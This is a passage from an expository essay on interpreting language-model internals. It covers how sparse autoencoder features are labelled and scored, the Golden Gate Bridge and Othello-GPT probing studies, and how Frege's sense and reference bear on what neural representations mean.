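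### How a sparse feature gets its name

In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed a procedure for labelling neurons that has since become standard for sparse features (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*). A researcher collects passages that activate the feature strongly. A language model, the explainer, reads them and writes a description. Another language model, the judge, then uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on new passages, and the description's score depends on how often the judge is right.

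The passages on which a feature is strongest may be unlike most of those on which it is active (has a strength above zero). Several descriptions may also fit the same passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists some of the roles of the word "Socrates" in an argument about mortality: it is a particular word, a name, the subject of a premise and part of a syllogism. If all the strongest passages were arguments of this kind, the explainer could use any of these roles to describe the feature.

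A description can also score perfectly without identifying what activates the feature. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In such a sample, the description "mentions of Socrates" correctly predicts that the feature is never active, but so does "mentions of Napoleon" if the sample doesn't mention him either. Researchers can avoid this by including passages on which the feature is active, but no score can distinguish two descriptions that make the same predictions on every test passage.

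An average score over a whole dictionary can also mislead, because some features contribute much more than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total strength of all features. In the median dictionary they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, had 7.8% of the total. The most dominant features tended to be less interpretable, so an average that counts every feature equally overstates how much of a typical activation the labels describe.

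### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known example of a labelled feature comes from the largest autoencoder, and its strongest responses were almost all to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature's strength at ten times its observed maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

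Anthropic tested the label by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's responses from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong responses scored highly. Weaker ones scored lower and included text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* pointed out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text at the feature's median strength was irrelevant to the bridge, and compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

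Templeton and colleagues defend labelling a feature by its strongest responses on the grounds that these affect the model's behaviour most. For example, suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 tokens about other things. The bridge tokens are only 10% of the tokens on which the feature is active, but they account for 69% of its total strength (1,000 of 1,450), so a label naming the bridge describes most of what the feature contributes. One commenter on the blog post objected that later layers may combine the weak responses with other features, so ignoring the weak responses could miss part of the computation.

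The content also depends on why the weak responses occur. Templeton and colleagues raise the possibility that strength expresses the model's confidence that the bridge is present. A weak response to another San Francisco landmark would then be a small error. Strength might instead express how closely the text is related to the bridge. The same response would then be correct, and "related to the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a better label. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because they measure only how well the text matches the label. The autoencoder may also have separated the features badly, in which case the weak responses tell us little about the model.

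### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature's specificity for a property is the probability that the property is present when the feature is active. Its sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the property is present. (Pohl and colleagues use the same two words for shares of information.) If a feature is active on 80 pictures, 72 of which show dogs, and 90 pictures in the whole set show dogs, its specificity for dogs is 72/80 = 0.9 and its sensitivity is 72/90 = 0.8.

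*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) tested both the specificity and the sensitivity of a feature that responds to Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic, including several occurrences of the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. One feature's low sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the model failed to detect the property.

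Arabic script is easy to recognise by its characters. To measure a feature's sensitivity to a more abstract property, a researcher needs an unbiased collection of texts that have the property, and Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring sensitivity for this reason. Tian and colleagues instead gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active, without any description of the feature, and asked for ten similar ones. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages on which it was active. In early trials they had included automated descriptions, but the new passages were then less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

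They applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. From a sample of 10,000 features, they kept 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded to shortened passages. Of these, 1,347 had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of those were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Bad imitations therefore can't explain most of the failures.

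Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though only 82 of 1,347 (6%) did. The true proportion may be higher, because their selection may have favoured simple features. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

A researcher can respond to either kind of failure by changing the label. If a dog feature is also active on some foxes, widening the label to "dog or fox" raises its specificity. If the feature is inactive on some dogs, narrowing the label to the kinds of dog that activate it raises its sensitivity. A label that listed every case that activates the feature would score perfectly on both measures without explaining anything. High scores therefore support a label only if it is short or the researcher chose it before seeing the cases.

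### Four readings of one feature

Another feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in a Python program. It is also active on similar bugs in other programming languages and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on "rihgt" in English walking directions. When Templeton and colleagues raised the feature's strength on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the result the program would have given without the bug.

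A researcher could read the feature's content in four ways.

| What the researcher examines | Suggested content |
|---|---|
| The inputs on which the feature is active | There is a mistake in this code |
| The output that the feature promotes | An error message comes next |
| The weights that connect it to the rest of the model | A marker for later positions to look up |
| The shortest description that fits | "Code error" |

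The entry for the weights is a conjecture, because Templeton and colleagues didn't publish that analysis. But the error message comes some tokens after the misspelling, and attention is the only part of a transformer layer that can move information from earlier positions to later ones. So if the feature is active only at the bug, it can affect the error message only through attention.

The input reading, "there is a mistake", resembles Neander's approach to content, and the output reading, "an error message comes next", resembles Millikan's. The feature is also active when a program exits with a code that signals failure, which a correct program may do on purpose. This fits the output reading slightly better. One could test the two readings with a bug inside a block that catches errors and continues silently, where there is a mistake but no message. The short label "code error" fits both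 readings, so it is easy to accept but doesn't settle which is right.

### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the usual procedure reveals when a feature is active but not what it does. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors, which need not be similar. The encoder vector is applied to the residual stream to determine whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

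Comparing the encoder's vector with the model's vector for each input token shows which tokens tend to activate the feature. Comparing the decoder's vector with the weights for each output token shows which tokens the feature promotes. Liu and Deng also calculate how the decoder's vector affects attention in the next layer, including what a position attends to and how strongly later positions attend to it. These calculations don't require example passages or a second language model.

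A feature counts as semantic here if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model itself, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One semantic feature's top ten included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests when judged by their output tokens.

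These percentages don't estimate how many features have a meaning, because Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer. At most half of that layer's features could pass, and about an eighth would pass if the three measures were unrelated. A code-error feature might also fail, since bugs need not share any words.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, and almost none matched a group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half matched output tokens and almost none matched input tokens. A researcher who checked only input tokens or only output tokens would miss most of the semantic features at one end of the network.

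Ablation supported Liu and Deng's analysis. They compared the effect of removing a semantic feature with the effect of removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of that feature's top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Features chosen for their role in attention also affected attention far more than their comparison features did. Such a feature may be important to the model's computation even if no list of words describes it.

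### Features with a role but no fixed output

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between values and pointers from programming in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. A value-like feature is associated with a piece of information, such as the country that Paris is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase.

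They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every next token changed. If *v*ᵢ is the vector of these changes in context *i*, scaled to length one, the agreement between *n* contexts is the average of *v*ᵢ · *v*ₖ over all pairs of different contexts. If removing a feature lowers only the score of "France" in two prompts, the changes point the same way and the agreement is 1. If removing a copying feature lowers only the score of "apple" in one prompt and only that of "car" in another, the changes are perpendicular and the agreement is 0.

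Hoang and colleagues studied three kinds of sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Four prompt-dependent tasks yielded 239 candidates for pointer-like features, counting a feature once for each task that selected it. Only three had one consistent output direction, as did 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data. But about 19% of those 10,632 had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions, compared with three of the 239 pointer-like candidates.

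The pointer-like features still affected the model's performance. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words and the model has to give the right label. Removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly reduced it to 93.6% on average.

Of the 239 candidates, 159 had effects that fitted none of the study's categories, so the study is better evidence against a fixed output than for any other pattern. If we define a copying feature's content by the output it promotes, that content is different in every prompt. Defining it by the feature's role gives a single content, "copy what came next", but this is more like an instruction than a description of anything in the text.

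### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs where a larger one has separate features for pugs, spaniels and other breeds. This is called feature splitting. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of the same model. A San Francisco feature in the smallest corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

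In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that is inactive when an "algebra" feature is active. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network has a dog direction, (1, 0), and a direction for what distinguishes pugs from other dogs, (0, 1). A spaniel produces the activation (1, 0), and a pug, which is also a dog, produces (1, 1).

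A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs the pug using a strength of 1 on each, for a total of 2. Suppose another dictionary has the same dog direction but gives its pug feature the direction (0.71, 0.71). It can reconstruct the pug with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty grows with the total strength, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the dog feature does not activate on pugs.

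The encoder can give the dog feature the weights (1, −1), which produce 1 for the spaniel and 0 for the pug. The feature then responds to dogs other than pugs, but its decoder adds the plain dog direction, so its inputs and output suggest different contents. An explainer who saw its strongest examples would call it "dog". This label has perfect specificity, but if a tenth of the dogs are pugs, its sensitivity is only 0.9. The gap comes from the dictionary, because the network's activations for the spaniel and the pug extend equally far along its own dog direction. Ablating the dog feature would leave the network's answers about pugs unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that those answers don't depend on the dog direction.

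Researchers disagree about how much dictionaries of different sizes have in common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* found that only seven of the 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest dictionary had related entries in the list for the largest. But a commenter replied that these lists were probably incomplete, so the missing features might be in the largest dictionary too.

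Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more stability. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. In some hierarchies, such as those of places or species, general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. This suggests that some splitting may reverse as dictionaries grow further, though the other 30% of features lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary.

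More stable units also tend to have more consistent meanings. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between the two across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. But the paper warns that even a well-defined unit may draw distinctions that match no human category. A stable feature may therefore lack an accurate short label.

The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes an assumption behind much of this work, that each unit in a dictionary stands for something people can interpret in isolation. Absorption conflicts with this assumption, because an inactive dog feature means "no dog" only if the pug feature is inactive too. Splitting is less of a problem, since "San Francisco" may be the right label for a feature in one dictionary and eleven narrower labels may be right for features in another. But it means that a label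 applies to a feature in a particular dictionary, so we need to say which dictionary we mean when we talk about the model's San Francisco feature.

### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that they judge this by five different criteria: the feature responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller components. A feature can meet one criterion and fail another, as several of the features above do.

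| Feature | A criterion it seems to meet | A criterion it fails or may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Short description | Coherent inputs, at low strengths |
| San Francisco, in the smallest dictionary | Short description | Can't be split |
| Code errors | Coherent inputs | Reliable detection, since other features may cover some errors |
| Copying | Single causal role | Reliable detection of a concept in the text |
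| Dogs, but silent on pugs | Coherent inputs | Reliable detection |

Numerical scores differ in the same way. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one existing score based on how similar a feature's inputs are to each other and another based on how much the feature helps classify a concept. A feature that was active on only half of all dogs, and on nothing else, could score high on similarity and low on classification. The similarity score also depends on a separate network to compare the inputs. If that network barely distinguishes wolves from dogs, a feature that responds to both will look monosemantic.

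*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* concludes that a feature is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe what makes a feature easy for people to understand.

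These two conditions give sensible results for most of the cases. The San Francisco feature may be monosemantic in an explanation of how the model distinguishes cities, but not in one of how it distinguishes neighbourhoods. A copying feature can meet them without having a fixed output. The dog feature that does not activate on pugs fails despite its coherent inputs, because the network's variable is "dog", not "dog other than a pug". The Golden Gate Bridge feature is harder to judge. Steering the feature to ten times its maximum activation makes the model write about the bridge, but this is far outside its normal range, so it is weak evidence about the variable the feature carries in ordinary text.

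Even a feature that meets both conditions may not have a settled content. Showing that a feature has only one meaning rules out a mixture of Socrates and Los Angeles, but "dog" and "furry shape" are each a single variable, so the two conditions don't determine which of them the feature represents.

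## One object under two aspects

So far, the rival contents have mostly been different properties, such as "dog" and "furry shape". A different problem arises when two descriptions fit the same thing. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but people used the two names long before anyone knew this. "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, but "the morning star is the evening star" reports a discovery. If a name's meaning were only the object it stands for, both sentences would give the same information.

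### Sense and reference

In 1892, Frege solved this puzzle by giving each name a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the object, and the sense is what he called "the mode of presentation", as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which uses the distinction to test language models, adds that one sense can have several wordings.

The distinction also explains why replacing one name with another for the same object can make a true sentence false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, Lois Lane believes Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, but it seems false that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly. The same man can't both have a property and lack it. Frege answered that after "believes that", a name stands for its usual sense, so swapping the names changes what the sentence is about.

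John Searle applied a similar idea to mental states in 1992. He argued that every representation presents its object under some aspects and not others, and called this its aspectual shape. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, though the same glass would satisfy both desires. Searle thought that behaviour and brain data could never fully settle which aspect a state has, and that only states that are at least potentially conscious have one. If he was right, no state in a network that couldn't be conscious has an aspect of its own. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that his only argument for tying aspects to consciousness is that he can't think of anything else that would separate real content from imitation. The way a system uses a state is one candidate, and researchers can study it in a network whether or not the network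 could be conscious.

### Black or white, mine or yours

The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, with black moving first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network receives only a list of squares, such as "E3, D3", and must predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

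We can describe the disc on a square by its colour or by its owner. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. These are the researchers' labels, and the network doesn't play for either side. Black plays the odd-numbered moves unless somebody has to pass, so a black disc is mine on odd moves and yours on even ones.

Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let *p* be +1 if the next move is odd and −1 if it is even, and let *o* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then *o* = *pc* and, because *p*² = 1, *c* = *po*. Suppose the activations contain *o* and *p* along separate directions, but not their product. A linear probe for colour can then compute only a weighted sum, *ao* + *bp* + *k*, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

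| Disc | Next move | *p* | *o* | Probe's score | Score must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | odd | +1 | +1 | *a* + *b* + *k* | positive |
| Black | even | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* + *k* | positive |
| White | odd | +1 | −1 | −*a* + *b* + *k* | negative |
| White | even | −1 | +1 | *a* − *b* + *k* | negative |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. But the two scores for white discs also add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. No weights can satisfy both requirements. A probe with a hidden layer can compute *c*, because |*o* + *p*| − 1 equals *c* in all four cases, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value.

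The difficulty disappears if the probe is trained only on odd moves, where the labels "black" and "mine" coincide. Nanda found that a linear probe trained this way was almost perfect, and that one trained on even moves pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

### What the probes and interventions found

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared probes at eight successive points in the network that Li and colleagues had trained (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). For each square, the linear ownership probe projects the activation onto three directions, "mine", "yours" and "empty", and chooses the direction with the highest projection (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly.

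| Point in the network | Linear probe for colour | Non-linear probe for colour | Linear probe for ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62.2 | – | 90.9 |
| 2nd | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3rd | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4th | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5th | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6th | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7th | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8th | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear colour probe's 75% accuracy may reflect hardly any information about colour. About 47% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47% + 53%/2, or about 73.5% of squares. In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with a stricter baseline, which uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips. This baseline was right on 80% of squares when they were labelled by colour, more than the linear colour probe.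 When they were labelled by ownership, the baseline was right on 81%, and the linear probe's 99% accuracy closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

To test whether the network uses ownership, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and chose one disc to flip in each. They added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the activations at each layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that disc flipped. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

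This result alone doesn't favour ownership over colour. On any given move, turning a disc from yours to mine also changes its colour. Li and colleagues intervened using a non-linear colour probe, adjusting activations until the probe's output changed, and this left only 0.12 errors on average. But their method computes a new adjustment for each activation, so it can push in opposite directions on odd and even moves. Nanda and colleagues used the same "mine" direction on every move. Adding it makes the network treat a disc as black when Black is about to move and as white when White is. Adding a direction that represented "black" would make the network treat the disc as black whoever was about to move.

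### Why ownership is the better label

The non-linear probe shows that colour is decodable, so we can't use decodability to choose between the two labels. The rules of the game give a reason to prefer ownership. If we swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. Legal moves therefore depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, and colour matters only when combined with the turn. On a theory like Shea's, a state's content is what it must correspond to in order to explain success at the task, and ownership explains the network's success directly.

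The network's internal processing fits this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, attended only to earlier moves by the player about to move, or only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version of the network and classified nearly all heads in its third and fourth layers as one of these two kinds. Nanda also noticed a neuron that was active when D1 was white and E2 black on odd moves, and when D1 was black and E2 white on even moves. In terms of ownership, D1 is yours and E2 is mine in both cases.

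Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting small decision trees that predicted each neuron's activity from the owner of each square, the last move and the discs it flipped. The trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Because the researchers didn't fit rival trees using colour, this shows only that ownership is sufficient to describe those neurons. They also switched off the neurons associated with a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did.

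The evidence is weaker in some parts of the network. When Hazineh and colleagues altered ownership in only one layer at a time, changes in the last two layers didn't affect the predicted moves, even though probes were near their most accurate there. A one-layer network also contained decodable ownership information that it didn't use. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. It still used the board to some extent, since their intervention reduced errors in late positions from 1.988 to 0.112.

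Another possibility is that the "mine" direction follows only whether the move's number is odd, rather than which player is about to move. Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels by whether a move was odd or even. If a player has no legal move, the opponent moves again, and the network has no token for a pass. Black, who normally plays the odd moves, then plays the even ones until the next pass. Positions after a pass could therefore show which of the two the direction follows. It more likely follows the player, since legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

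In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed that the 192 directions of the linear probes (64 squares with three labels each) share a simpler structure. They gave each square *s* a vector *r*ₛ and each label *y* a vector *f*ᵧ, and represented the whole board as the sum of the products *r*ₛ*f*ᵧᵀ, one for each square with its current label. A probe with this structure reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Changing a square's label within the structure also changed the predicted moves to match, with almost no errors. "Mine" therefore seems to be a single component that the network combines with different squares, as a predicate can combine with different names.

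### Numerals as strings and magnitudes

Numerals provide a second case. As a string of digits, 911 is closer to 811 than to 899, because only one digit differs, but as a magnitude it is closer to 899. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The first was the smallest number of single-digit changes, insertions and deletions that turns one string into the other, and the second was based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms.

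| How the prompt presented the numbers | Both distances | Magnitude only | String only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numerals | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Marked as integers, int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Marked as strings, str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The table shows what share of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models. Marking the numbers as integers or strings shifted the ratings in the expected direction, but both distances still contributed.

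Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The magnitude probe's output had a correlation of 0.917 with magnitude distance and 0.393 with string distance. The string probe's output had a correlation of 0.650 with string distance and 0.527 with magnitude distance. They interpret this as evidence that the two representations are entangled. But the two distances are correlated. If they weren't, the shares they explain separately for plain numerals, 0.61 and 0.21, would add up to the 0.73 they explain together, but they add up to 0.82. Each probe's output would therefore correlate somewhat with the other distance even if it matched its own distance perfectly.

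The two kinds of similarity can affect a model's decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to 785 parts per million, one with 685 or one with 791. The correct answer is 791, but 685 is more similar as a string because it differs from 785 by only one digit. With three-digit numbers, the proportion of answers that chose the more similar string ranged from 0.02% for GPT-4o to 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. With five-digit numbers, it rose to 0.41% and 47%.

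However, a string and a magnitude are not two aspects of one object. The string "911" is a numeral that stands for the number 911. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar confusion about words. Istanbul is Constantinople, and "Istanbul" has eight letters, but it doesn't follow that "Constantinople" does, because the second premise is about the name, not the city. A model that treats 785 as close to 685 in a task about numbers has responded to the numerals.

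Two notations for the same number are closer to Frege's example. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. In Mistral-7B, one linear probe could recover magnitudes from both notations with a typical error of 2.3%, or about 19% in text from scientific papers. Across seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes could tell which number was larger with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. The models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, although Yuchi and colleagues found that models could compare numbers in the same notation perfectly.

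Two of these models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, nearly always chose the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the single worked example in the prompt. These errors are a failure to do the task. They don't show that the models represent one number in two unconnected ways, as Lois Lane thinks of one man both as Superman and as Clark Kent without connecting what she knows about each.

It is also uncertain whether the two notations share one representation of magnitude. A probe trained on ordinary numerals explained 56% of the variation in magnitude when tested on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained only 34% when tested on ordinary numerals. A probe trained on both explained over 99.8%. The notations may share a direction that the single-notation probes missed because their data also contained cues specific to one notation, or the probe trained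 on both may have combined two separate directions.

In embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, the wording of a measurement seems to affect the vector more than the quantity does. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of these models on expressions such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters". Two widely used models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, presumably because both contain ".5". They also measured how well similarity between vectors ranked quantities by their actual distance, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 100. The best model scored 50.3. In a separate test, training a linear probe to pick out the useful dimensions raised the average score by only 3 points. Like Frege's two names, "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" share a reference, but the vectors contain little sign that such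 expressions stand for the same length.

### Are aspects only further properties?

An opponent of the Fregean reading can accept the Othello results and deny that they involve senses. On this view, being black and being mine are two properties of one disc, just as being red and being heavy are two properties of one brick. A state that represents the disc as mine therefore attributes a different property to it than a state that represents it as black.

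For Othello, the opponent seems to be right. Two predicates are accidentally co-extensive if they apply to exactly the same things but might not have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a garage containing three cars, which are also the only three Bentley racing cars in existence. "Car in the garage" and "Bentley racing car" apply to the same cars, but a Bugatti could have been there instead. Similarly, "black" and "mine" apply to the same discs on an odd move, but on the next move "mine" applies to the white discs. We can therefore explain why one linear probe succeeds and the other fails by saying that being black and being mine are different properties.

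The structure Lee and colleagues found also supports the opponent. Frege's two names differ in how they pick out Venus. In Othello-GPT, a square's vector picks out the place on the board, and the vector for "mine" represents a property of the disc there. Ownership is therefore part of what the network attributes to the disc, not a way of picking it out. A network would be a closer parallel to Frege if it had two ways of picking out one square, such as "D3" and "the square just played", and treated the disc there as "mine" under one description but not the other.

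The opponent has a harder time with 570 and 5.7 × 10², because they stand for the same number in every possible case, so no property of the number can distinguish them. The opponent can still say that the model responds to differences between the notations, such as length and digits. Patching could test this explanation. A researcher would find a direction that carries magnitude in both notations, then change the value along it by the same amount for each, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model's answers changed equally, later layers would be using magnitude the same way in both, and differences between the notations could explain the remaining errors. If the answers changed for only one notation, the model's use of magnitude would depend on how the prompt presented it, as the Fregean reading predicts. Yuchi and colleagues did not intervene on activations while the models were answering.

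Even then, the opponent could say that the model has two vehicles with the same content, connected differently to later layers. To answer this, a Fregean needs to say what a sense is in a network. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* quotes Michael Dummett's description of sense as "a way to determine its reference", which suggests looking at how the network computes a state.

Othello-GPT shows how this could work. "Mine" and "black on odd moves, white on even ones" apply to the same discs in every game without passes, so no board from such a game can separate them. But a network could identify these discs by two routes, either working out each disc's colour and then combining it with the turn, or tracking the two players' moves separately from the start. Evidence from the attention heads and the earliest probes in the table favours the second route. At that stage, a linear probe already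 decodes ownership with 90.9% accuracy, but colour with only 62.2%. If a sense is such a route, there is evidence about which sense the network uses. The opponent can accept the same evidence and call the route an algorithm rather than a sense, and no further experiment on the network would settle which word to use.

Even the route may not help with some pairs of descriptions. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could represent distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly. Squared distance is the more convenient label because Newton's law uses it, but they suggest that the natural choice may be "in the eye of the beholder". Distances are never negative, so each squared distance corresponds to exactly one distance. Any intervention that changes one therefore changes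 the other, and any result described in terms of distance can be described equivalently in terms of its square.

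## Names, descriptions and the individual referred to

Suppose a story mentions two brown dogs, Rex and Bruno, that look exactly alike. A state that represented only properties, such as being a brown dog, would not distinguish Rex from Bruno. A state about Rex should differ from a state about Bruno even if the story attributes the same properties to both. It should still be about Rex after his owner, Anna, sells him or dyes his fur. It should also be the same state, or at least a connected one, whether the story calls him "Rex" or "the dog Anna used to own". Researchers have mostly tested these requirements one at a time.

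### Mentions that cluster by individual

Different things can share a name, as the country and the US state called "Georgia" do, and a single thing can have several names, such as the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested whether activations sort such mentions by what they refer to. They recorded activations from five language models at mentions in about 160,000 sentences. They entered each sentence twice and used the activations from the second copy because the models read from left to right and would have processed the whole sentence by then.

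They scored the sorting by purity and inverse purity, which resemble precision and recall. Purity falls if the cluster around the average activation for Joe Biden also contains mentions of other people. Inverse purity falls if mentions of Biden lie outside that cluster. In a simplified example, the cluster contains ten mentions, eight of which refer to Biden, and the data contain 16 mentions of Biden in total. Purity is then 8/10 = 0.8, inverse purity is 8/16 = 0.5, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is about 0.62.

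Sakata and colleagues combined each model's F1 scores on easy and hard cases into a single number. At their best layers, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on things with several names, far above the scores for fixed word vectors, which ignore context. In Llama-2 7B, the representations of the two Georgias were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by the eighth layer. The models did worse when the names for the same thing had little in common. Llama-2 7B had an F1 of 0.5 for a basketball team that goes by both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés.

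Information about identity occupies few of the activation's dimensions. Llama-2 7B's F1 was 0.90 in 20 dimensions, only 3% below its score in all 4,096. Sakata and colleagues found these 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to choose the directions that best separate the groups. The researchers had to reduce the number of dimensions because random vectors also scored almost perfectly in high dimensions. Like a successful probe, the result shows that identity can be decoded from the 20 dimensions, but not that the model uses them.

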